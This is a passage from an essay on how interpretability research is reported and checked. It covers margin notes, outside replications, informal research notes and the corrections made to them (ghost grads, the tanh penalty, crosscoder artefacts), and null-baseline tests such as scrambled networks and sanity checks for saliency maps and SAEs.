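A more important note in the same paper says that all the models, apart from a few trained on different data, saw the same tokens in the same order. Without this note, a reader might count the dozens of models that changed at the same point in training as independent confirmations, when something in the data at that point could have affected them all. However, the main text reports that the change also happened in small models trained on a different dataset, which makes this explanation less likely.

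The other note reports that removing most of the heads that are not induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. The researchers explain that a damaged model is worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more for context to improve. With invented numbers, the loss might rise from 3.0 to 3.4 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.8 at the 500th. The model is worse at both positions, but the gap between them has grown from 0.4 to 0.6, and this gap is the paper's measure of in-context learning. The paper's strongest evidence depends on this measure, so the main text should mention that it can increase when a model gets worse.

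### How often people read notes

The closest large measurement of how often people open notes comes from Wikipedia, where footnotes mostly contain sources. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of the English edition used citations during two four-week periods. Readers hovered over a citation on about 1.4% of page views, counting only hovers that kept the pop-up visible for more than a second. They clicked through to a cited source on 0.29% of page views (0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). Hovering was by far the most common way to use a citation on a computer, but it was rare on phones, which have no mouse.

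People also clicked on references more often in shorter and lower-quality articles. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), an overview of research on Wikipedia's readers, suggests that such articles probably don't satisfy readers' need for information. If research papers work the same way, readers will have the least reason to open a note when the main text is clear and confident. The Wikipedia figures can't show how many researchers open the notes in a circuits-style paper, because someone planning to build on an experiment reads differently from someone looking up a date of birth, but they do give authors a reason not to assume that every reader opens them.

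Notes that are always visible may work better than notes that require hovering. *Sidenotes In Web Design*, an essay on the writer gwern's website, argues that hiding notes behind a click removes their main advantage, that the reader only has to glance sideways. It quotes the typographer Robert Bringhurst, who considered sidenotes the easiest kind of note to find and read. Both are opinions from people with a lot of experience in page design, without measurements to support them.

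The evidence on definitions is better and comes from scientific papers. In *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols*, Head, Lo and colleagues (2020) first watched nine students read a technical text of their choice. Eight were confused by a term, and many of the nine were reluctant to look words up because they expected it to take too much effort. The researchers then built a reading tool that shows a paper's own definition of a term or symbol when the reader clicks on it. In a controlled study, 27 researchers used the full tool, a version with only one of its features, and an ordinary PDF reader. With the full tool, they answered questions about a paper significantly faster and were more confident in their answers.

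They also looked at significantly less of the paper. This saves time for someone who needs a definition, but they may see fewer of its qualifications. Head and colleagues also warn that interactive text can distract people. Built-in explanations of words improved comprehension in studies of language learners, while added hyperlinks made comprehension worse in some studies. This evidence supports using notes for definitions, but none of it tests whether readers remember a qualification better when it is in a note or in the sentence.

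### What happens when the text is copied

A note beside a claim is easier to find than a paragraph in an appendix, but its qualification is lost when someone quotes only the claim. For example, someone can quote the sentence about separate pathways for dog heads accurately and still leave out the direct connections. Adding "partly" to that sentence would have kept the qualification in the quote.

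In the PDF copy of their paper, Olsson and colleagues recommend reading the web version instead. The PDF turns the margin notes into the kind of endnotes they were meant to replace, listing all 31 near the end, after the comments from other researchers and the log of corrections. The remark about anecdata, now note 12, is many pages away from the mention of *Harry Potter*.

### Statements of who did what

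Circuits-style papers also list what each author contributed. Olah and colleagues group contributions under writing, research and infrastructure. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has 16 authors, lists them by result, noting for example that Olah suggested the basic toy model and Nelson Elhage ran the experiments. This gives credit fairly and lets readers know whom to ask about a particular graph.

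A contributions statement can occasionally reveal something about the evidence. The one in the induction-heads paper credits Catherine Olsson with most of the work, including "many iterations of experiments that didn't make it into the final paper". Most research involves discarded experiments, but a reader judging the paper would want to know whether any of these contradicted its claims, and wouldn't expect to learn about them from a list of contributions.

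### Comments from outside researchers

Some papers on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* end with signed comments from researchers outside the team. The team says it took the idea from the Circuits thread and from an experiment that Distill ran in 2019 with a new paper on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people don't notice but a classifier gets them wrong. For that paper, researchers had altered pictures of dogs, for example, until a classifier saw cats, then labelled the pictures as cats. A new network trained on such images could recognise ordinary cats. The researchers concluded that the alterations contained patterns that help to identify cats, although people can't see them.

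In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Distill published six comments with replies. Some commenters had spent weeks on new experiments. Two, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the main result with their own code. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples without useful patterns, which suggested that some adversarial examples are bugs.

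Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues responded by narrowing their claims. Their *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) lists two "non-claims", things they had not meant to say, which they promised to add to the paper. The first non-claim was that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, which is a natural way to read the paper's title, "Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features".

The comments on *Toy Models of Superposition* include replications by researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. They wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. This is a stronger check than rerunning the original code, which would repeat any bugs in it. All of them got matching results for the experiments they repeated.

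Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported in a comment that the conditions under which superposition appears depend heavily on the activation function, the operation (such as ReLU) that a network applies to its neurons. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, and found a solution the authors had not known was possible without correlated features. When both features are common and important, the network may give each a weight of about 1/√2. Its output for both is then their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, so it can't tell them apart. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

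Lee Sharkey and colleagues, whose SAE had worked on toy data, also tried the method on a small language model, with inconclusive results. They thought their autoencoders might have been too small or not trained for long enough.

Neel Nanda's comment was the most informative about real features. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A probe with a hidden layer could detect from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, but a linear probe could not. This was evidence against the idea that features are directions. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features that were linear, and Nanda found that it was. The model predicts moves for both sides, so it represents a square as "mine" or "my opponent's", and a linear probe can detect that. When he edited the activations along these directions,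 the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

Nanda considers this a real test because the idea's prediction went against the evidence at the time and turned out to be right. But Olah had not said which features to look for, so if Nanda had found none, a defender of the idea could have told him to keep looking.

The replications confirm that the toy networks behave as the paper describes, but they leave open how much real networks resemble them. The absence of any failed replication is also weaker evidence than it was in 2019, when Distill's editors chose the commenters on the adversarial examples paper. *Toy Models of Superposition* printed comments from people its authors had invited after discussing the results with them, so an uninvited sceptic would have had to publish elsewhere.

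The comments on the induction-heads paper also came from invited researchers. In one, Adam Scherlis of Redwood described replacing the attention pattern of an induction head in a two-layer model with an idealised version that attended only to exact matches and to the first token. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row as well recovered another 10%. The textbook description of an induction head therefore left about a quarter of its effect unexplained, even in a very small model.

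Readers may not see all the comments, because authors can add them to a web page long after publication. The web version of *Toy Models of Superposition* has nine comments from outside researchers, but a PDF from September 2022 has only three. The PDF does not include Sharkey's results with sparse autoencoders or Nanda's work on Othello.

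## Informal research notes

The comments on *Toy Models of Superposition* could be attached to the paper itself, but many results have no existing paper to accompany. Informal research notes give researchers a place to publish results that nobody wants to write eight pages about, such as a method that failed or a change to the training code that helped a little.

Anthropic's interpretability team has published collections of these notes, called *Circuits Updates*, since May 2023. The team has described them as monthly, but Anthropic's feed lists 19 issues in the 38 months to June 2026, with a six-month gap before the last two. Some longer notes have their own pages.

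The issues open with a notice that has hardly changed in three years. In it, the team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary work a colleague shares "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", rather than like a mature paper. The team explains that some notes are early reports on larger projects and others make minor points that will probably never become papers.

### What the issues contain

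Some notes revise a team's earlier work. In January 2023, Anthropic researchers described a small network that memorised its training data when it had up to about 1,000 examples and learned general features when it had more than 10,000. They couldn't tell what it was doing in between, and they worried that it might be a counterexample to their view that networks store features in superposition. In *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, they reported that the puzzle was an artefact of poor training. When they tried a range of learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. In the same issue, they wrote that they were no longer certain about an earlier example of superposition in attention heads.

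Other notes report failures. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, the team began its research on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, with tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, expecting them to be easier than language models. The features it found looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit. But reconstructing the networks' activations accurately required either many active features per image or about as many features as images, so the templates might have been just groups of similar pictures. The team eventually switched to language models, which led to *Towards Monosemanticity*.

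The notes also include opinion and comments on other people's research. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 has an essay by Tom Henighan about caloric, a substance that scientists once used to explain heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot reasoned from it to a principle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis might also prove both wrong and useful. The March 2024 update discusses another group's SAEs for a model that plays Othello. These had around 60 to 100 features active at a time in a model with 128 dimensions, and Anthropic's team warned that in its experience such features tend to respond to unrelated things when only weakly active. A peer reviewer might have made the same remark, but normally only the authors and editors would have read it.

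An informal note can be a polished summary of a full paper. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Kevin Der and two colleagues described SAEs trained on the average of a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation, instead of on each token. This gives a person far fewer features to read. A language model judging the two kinds of SAE preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking that turn out of ten (74% accuracy, against 95% for the per-token features). The researchers referred readers to their full paper, but the note still appeared under the usual request not to treat it like one.

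### A recommendation withdrawn in two months

The quickest correction concerned a training trick called ghost grads. Some features in an SAE stop activating during training, which wastes computing power. Ghost grads add a term to the loss that pushes these "dead" features towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. On 23 January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton recommended the method as significantly better than their previous one, although it roughly doubled the computation needed.

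A month later, their colleague Tom Conerly reported a bug that had made the code treat every feature as dead at the start of training. Training went worse when he removed the bug. He added that ghost grads were a big improvement for one-layer models but had made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. On 21 March the team wrote that, after other changes and bug fixes, it no longer saw a meaningful benefit from ghost grads. By April it had stopped using the method, since fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training anyway.

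The team also added a line at the top of the January and February notes to say that its views had changed and to point to the March issue, so someone who finds the original recommendation through a search engine will see the correction first. But a group that had adopted ghost grads in January could have spent two months using twice the compute for little or no benefit.

### The tanh penalty

Work on the tanh penalty started with a known fault in SAEs. The usual way to limit the number of active features is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each feature's activation. This also makes activations too small, because an SAE can reduce the penalty by shrinking the activation of a feature that should be strongly active. The team thought this shrinkage partly explained why its SAEs preserved less of the language model's performance than the team had hoped.

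In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024, Jermyn and colleagues described replacing the L1 penalty on SAE activations with (A/B) tanh(Bx), where x is the activation and A and B are constants. Tanh rises steeply near zero and then flattens out. If A and B are both 1, the penalty on an activation of 0.1 is about 0.1 with either function. For activations of 5 and 10, the L1 penalties are 5 and 10, but the tanh penalties are both about 1, so shrinking these activations barely reduces the tanh penalty.

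The researchers judged the result by how many features were active at a time and how much of the model's performance survived when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The tanh SAEs offered a better combination of the two, often by a wide margin, but the researchers found their features much harder to interpret. Many more features than before were active very frequently, some on over 10% of inputs, and a feature that common is unlikely to have one specific meaning.

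They tried a wide range of values for A and B and several changes to the SAE's design, without success. Even a strong penalty didn't eliminate the frequent features, as it should have if the problem were that tanh put too little total pressure on features to switch off. They concluded that the approach "no longer seems promising".

The researchers found the fault in this result themselves and published the good numbers together with the bad features. Two weeks later, Olah and Jermyn used the case in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* to warn about relying on summary statistics.

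Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025 sets out a new recipe for training SAEs that uses a tanh sparsity penalty, although the team's February 2024 note on tanh had reported features that were active too often. The recipe differs from the 2024 version in other ways, including a threshold below which a feature's activation becomes zero, and perhaps one of these changes solved the problem. The researchers don't mention the earlier problem or say whether it was solved, but they do say that they haven't tested every choice in the recipe separately. The 2024 note on tanh has no line about changed views, although the note on ghost grads on the same page has one. Someone who reads only the 2024 note will therefore think that the team abandoned tanh. The 2025 recipe also gives its readers no reason to check for features that are active too often.

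The January recipe also needed an erratum. An earlier version gave the range for the SAE's random starting weights as ±1/n, where n is the input size, instead of ±1/√n. For an input of size 10,000, the error makes the starting weights a hundred times too small. The correction is at the top of the note but has no date, so a group that copied the formula can't easily tell whether it used the wrong version.

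### The crosscoder note

The other case is more serious, because the fault was in a result that many readers found exciting. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 25 October 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE. Researchers can use it to compare two models, such as a base model and the chatbot made from it by further training. The crosscoder learns one list of features for both models. Each feature has a single activation but two vectors, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's vector for the base model has a length of zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chatbot.

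Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each feature's vectors in the two models, the features fell into three "obvious groups": those shared by both models, those only in the base model, and those only in the finished model. The last two groups each had between four and five thousand features. If the groups were real, researchers could learn what further training had added to a model by reading a few thousand features instead of a million.

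The researchers hedged this work heavily. They called it preliminary and below the standard of their full papers, described their examples of exclusive features as cherry-picked, and said that most exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. But they didn't suggest that the three groups might be a product of the method.

Connor Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum's index of posts on the subject, dates their replication to 27 October, two days after the note. They called the note a "paper" in their title, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

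On 19 February 2025, Anthropic published its own follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, in which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why the exclusive features were so hard to interpret. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Using artificial data, the researchers traced this to competition between features for limited space. A shared feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations, so an exclusive feature has to carry more information to compete with it. When the researchers reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for shared information and penalised them less, most exclusive features had one clear meaning.

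The researchers also mentioned that exclusive features appear only when the penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's two vectors. If the penalty treats the two vectors as one long vector, none appear. This was a strong hint that the penalty might be creating the groups, but the researchers presented it as a design choice.

### What outside researchers found

In April 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty was indeed the problem. They identified two ways it can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

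In the first case, called complete shrinkage, both models represent a concept, but the base model does so more weakly. The penalty grows with the length of each vector, so training can lower the total loss by shrinking the base model's vector to zero, even though this adds a small reconstruction error.

They call the other latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept equally well, with vectors of length 1. For each unit of activation, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and so do two separate features, one for each model. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, even though the shared feature describes the models correctly. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

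To measure how common this was, they calculated, for each feature that seemed to belong only to the chat model, the multiple of it that best fit the base model's activations. For a truly exclusive feature, this multiple should be close to zero. Their own crosscoder, trained on Gemma 2 2B, produced 3,176 such features, and most failed the test. They concluded that the three groups were "an artifact of the loss function rather than a meaningful distinction".

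They also found a remedy called BatchTopK, a method that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and doesn't penalise the length of the vectors. Most of the exclusive features it found passed the test. The researchers then added some of these features to the base model's activations and fed the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few tokens of a reply, adding the half of these features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original kind of crosscoder, ranking features by vector length gave no such advantage.

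This criticism did not invalidate crosscoders. The old and new versions captured about the same amount of the difference between the models, and the old one did contain some truly exclusive features. The mistake was to assume that a vector of length zero identified them. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models, so their results don't show how many of the exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet were artefacts.

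Someone found the fault in just under six months, which is quick compared with the three years between the induction-heads paper and Yin and Steinhardt's experiments. But the replication that appeared after two days hadn't caught it, since repeating a method confirms that it produces the reported pattern but can't show what the pattern means. Kissane and colleagues used the same penalty in their replication, and Minder and colleagues found similar artefacts in the resulting crosscoder.

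Anthropic's crosscoders kept finding almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each of the two models, but the crosscoder in Kissane and colleagues' replication did not. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the symmetry came from Anthropic's own models or training setup.

The October note still has no line at the top pointing readers to either follow-up. In their introduction, Minder and colleagues call the crosscoder "a novel and scalable tool" and don't mention that its inventors had asked people to treat the work like a talk at a lab meeting.

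### Notes from other groups

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first collection of notes in April 2024 and described it as "inspired by" Anthropic's. It mixed first steps on larger projects with replications and negative results. *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported on using SAE features to steer a model's behaviour. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss only from 2.88 to 3.06, whereas deleting them raised it above 10. By this measure the SAE preserved about 97.5% of the model's performance, but the researchers doubted that the SAE was very good because most of its 131,072 features were dead. They offered the steering results as "tentative evidence" that SAEs were useful. A year later the team released its negative results on SAEs in the same informal way, and its updates have continued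 into 2026.

The practice has also spread elsewhere. Goodfire published its replication of circuit tracing as a web article, and Anthropic's alignment researchers have their own site, whose posts the *Transformer Circuits Thread* sometimes links to. Individual researchers had been posting notes on forums for longer. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a forum post by a member of another team, credits the idea behind both teams' work to an "interim research report" by Lee Sharkey and two co-authors, although the post's author wasn't sure how directly the report had influenced Anthropic.

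### Whether notes do more good than harm

That interim report is one of the best arguments for notes, because other teams might have started later if Sharkey and his co-authors had waited to finish a paper. Notes also make failures public. Few journals would publish an article about failing to understand a network that recognises handwritten digits, but anyone planning the same project would want to know that Anthropic had tried.

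Because notes are often about small pieces of work, outsiders can build on them with few resources. In December 2024 Anthropic published a note on tracking how a model's features change during further training. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* adapted the method to a model with 33 million parameters, and its released code runs in under an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Another paper, *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, cites Anthropic's note on tanh in a discussion of possible penalties.

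A request to treat a research note like a lab-meeting talk works less well on a web page, where readers can't ask the author what she checked. They may also trust the results more than she asked them to. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that the field had about 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. When a team that makes up about a third of the field recommends a training method, even casually, other people are likely to try it.

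The notice also applies equally to Henighan's essay, an untested recipe and an experiment backed by a full paper, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. The evidence labels in the induction-heads paper, whatever their faults, varied from claim to claim. Some notes include more specific hedges. In January 2024, for example, the team compared its descriptions of features in an eight-layer model to a biologist's field notes and said it had moderate confidence in them. Since mid-2024, some notes have also named a colleague as editor, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024 does for an essay by Olah. This shows that someone else read the text, but not whether anyone reran an experiment.

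The three cases suggest that notes do more good than harm when their authors keep them up to date. The ghost-grads recommendation was wrong for most purposes, but it now does little damage because the correction appears above it. Adding a similar line to the crosscoder note would take a few minutes, but only Anthropic can edit the page.

### A proposal to collect the scattered results

Lan and colleagues want to make corrections less dependent on the original authors. They point out that researchers already review one another's work continuously, in forum comments, chat servers, social media threads and private messages. Much of this is hard to find later, and sites delete some of it. They cite a forum comment on the well-known GPT-2 circuit from 2023. A researcher had tested the circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but people who read only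 the paper wouldn't know this.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for results that don't fit in a paper, including critiques, failed experiments, replications and half-finished work. Researchers could upload code and data, and others could continue abandoned projects. The platform would record who contributed what, so people could get credit even for checking a single graph. The community would also turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge.

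Their system for tracking what each claim depends on is the part most relevant to the crosscoder case. The claim that Claude 3 Sonnet had thousands of exclusive features depended on the assumption that a vector of length zero means a model lacks the concept. On the proposed platform, someone could have recorded that link in October 2024. When Minder and colleagues refuted the assumption, the system would have marked the claim as doubtful and alerted everyone following it. But someone would first have had to notice the assumption, which was the hard part in this case, and write it down.

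Lan and colleagues worry that guidelines could give a "false sense of rigor" to any study that passes a checklist, so they want the guidelines to set only minimal requirements and to count as one consideration among many. The crosscoder replication, for example, could have met the criteria "replicated by an outside group" and "code released" while containing the same artefacts as the original.

A more practical difficulty is that the platform needs many active users, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge it doesn't yet have. They hope that public profiles of people's reviews will attract researchers who now get little reward for checking others' work. A simpler service already exists. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (April 2026) announced a crowdsourced index of interpretability tools, papers and replications. They built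 it because AI models have made small research projects so cheap, often requiring a few dollars and a good prompt, that people can no longer find one another's results.

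## The case for qualitative evidence and the objections to it

Much of the evidence in circuits-style papers consists of pictures and examples, without a statistical test. Olah and Jermyn defended this kind of evidence in their March 2024 note *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They wanted qualitative results to count as full evidence and proposed a way to recognise the trustworthy ones. They did not object to measurement.

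### The argument

Olah and Jermyn start from the fact that the field is young. A physicist studying gravitational waves can choose a measurement for which general relativity and a particular rival theory predict different results, because there are few plausible theories. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to know why the Sun shines could have tested every available hypothesis and still failed, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions. Interpretability researchers are closer to the second physicist, since they aren't even sure that "features" are the right thing to look for. They first have to find out which hypotheses are worth testing, and a single number is little help with that.

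A single number also hides most of the data behind it. The standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. On a graph, one is a loose scatter around a straight line and another is a smooth curve.

Researchers in a mature field know what their usual metrics leave out, but Olah and Jermyn complain that a paper in a young field may define a metric, declare that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it very rigorously, with error bars. They call this "cargo-cult science", Richard Feynman's term for work that imitates the outward form of science, because nobody has checked that the metric tracks the property. Their examples include their own team's tanh SAEs.

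They conclude that a qualitative result can stand without a metric if it shows a "signal of structure", a pattern that "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source" and so must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands what. They compare it to statistical significance. A significance test checks one prediction against chance, whereas a signal of structure is an unpredicted pattern far too complex to have arisen by chance.

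Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. A lens can distort an image, but it can't produce rows of compartments. They make the same argument about DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever an image classifier detects in a picture, and about the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. They think such patterns are convincing even when the researcher has cherry-picked them, since Hooke's cells would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting those.

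Olah and Jermyn also warn that when a result depends on several things, such as a network and its input, researchers should consider each as a possible source of the pattern. For example, some saliency maps, which highlight pixels in an image, look highly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original photograph.

### What a young field can already test

The description of the field is still fair, since Barez and colleagues call its scope and standards "still evolving". The historical examples are weaker support. All of them, including cells, are discoveries that held up, so they can't show how often a striking pattern has misled people.

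Even in a young field, researchers can always test the hypothesis that a pattern has nothing to do with what the network learned. This requires a null baseline, where they run the same method on something that has nothing to find. One such baseline is a copy of the network with scrambled weights, which takes a few lines of code to make and has no equivalent in the study of the Sun.

### Saliency maps on scrambled networks

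The best-known null baseline in interpretability is older than the Circuits thread. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with random numbers. They worked back from the output through 17 stages until no learned weights remained. A saliency map that explains what the network has learned should degrade as the weights are replaced.

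Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. Two simpler methods passed the test. Integrated gradients, a popular method, gave a mixed result. In its maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several stages. But the maps also mark whether each pixel counts for or against the decision, and those signs lost their correlation with the original almost immediately. The failure therefore showed up in a statistic that included the signs, but not in the maps' appearance or in other statistics that ignored the signs or measured visual similarity.

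Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a neural network. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

A null baseline can also mislead. In a photograph of a single bird, a good explanation and an edge detector will both outline the bird, so similar maps may reflect the photograph more than the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed tests on images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label.

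### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

An SAE has the same problem as a saliency map, because a model's activations depend on the text it reads as well as on what it has learned. Anthropic tested for this in *Towards Monosemanticity* by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of its one-layer model and training an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or LaTeX, with no sensible interpretation that the researchers could find. The researchers concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

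In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the finished models, on the same models before training, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even repeated tokens had different inputs.

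A language model described 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in a text. In the largest Pythia model, features from the random versions of the model scored about as well as features from the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

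Heap and colleagues noticed that many SAE features respond to only one token, which makes them easy to describe. They therefore measured how widely each feature's activation spreads across tokens, using the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

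These results support Olah and Jermyn's complaint about metrics. The usual score did not distinguish a trained network from a random one, and the researchers found a better measure after looking at examples. A careful reader might also have seen the problem, because one feature from a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", yet the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

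But the null baseline exposed the faulty metric. Without scores from random models, a high score for the trained model would have looked like success. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores are poor evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. They set one of these to random values and trained only the rest. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

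On Gemma 2 2B, the mild version performed almost as well as ordinary SAEs. Descriptions of its features were about 87% accurate, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs, and it did equally well on a test of editing some facts, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing others. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variation in the activations, while ordinary SAEs explained 85%. SAEs with a completely frozen part did clearly worse on some tests, explaining only about 60% of the variation.

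Calling the mild version "random" is an overstatement, because its directions can still learn a good deal. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can aim that component anywhere in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The frozen versions are the cleaner baseline, and the gap between them and ordinary SAEs suggests that training the whole SAE has some benefit.

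The examples are a bigger problem for Olah and Jermyn. Korznikov and colleagues read the text that activated the best features of their partly random SAEs and found coherent themes, such as words about kindness or references to future events and deadlines. These patterns may well be real, since the language model itself was fully trained. But a reader who saw only these examples would think that the SAE had identified the model's own features.

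Cherry-picking also matters more here than it did for Hooke. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features in such a large collection will match a concept by chance. To judge the ten best features, a reader needs to know how good the ten best would be in an SAE with random parts.

A separate experiment used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

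### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scan using a method common at the time. Regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions. A scan contains thousands of small regions, and unless the analysis corrects for testing so many, some will seem to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, saliency maps, SAEs and even methods for finding circuits can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against scrambled versions of the network. If B is the number of scrambled copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048,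 which is low enough to be significant at the 0.05 level.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, the probes on the real model did not do significantly better at any layer. A probe can pick up clues that are already in the words, even after random layers have mixed them.

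Some findings survived comparison with a null baseline. Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. Much of the information was already in the embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the model. But probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on the final layers of copies that kept the embeddings and had random layers. The comparison supported a smaller, more precise claim about what the layers add.

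The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This is a large concession to Olah and Jermyn, who say that finding hypotheses is a young field's main task. The exemption covers a researcher who reports a strange pattern and asks what it might be, but not one who cites the pattern as proof of what a network has learned.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Passing a null baseline isn't enough, because a method can find real structure and still give a different answer each time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied a popular family of methods that estimate how much each connection in a model affects its answer and keep the most important ones as the circuit. They tested these methods on GPT-2 Small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using three standard tasks.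 One task, which Goodfire had also used, was to give a later year for the end of a war than for its start.

For each model and task, they resampled the original examples 100 times, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that overlap if they shared about 72.

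Changing the method's settings could matter even more. On the task about years, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in one Llama model, with only three connections in common (an overlap of 0.086). The two circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of the examples. A paper could have shown a diagram of either one, and readers would have had no reason to suspect the other existed.

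Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 samples. Their measure counts every connection equally, so overlap might be low even when an important core of connections stays the same. Some of the instability may be noise that more data would reduce. The rest may arise because data can't single out one circuit without further identification assumptions.

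### Whether a reader can check

Olah and Jermyn can reply that their definition already deals with most of these cases. By that definition, a map that survives when the network is random has "come from another source", so it is not a signal of structure. They themselves made this point about saliency maps and asked for a separate argument or experiment.

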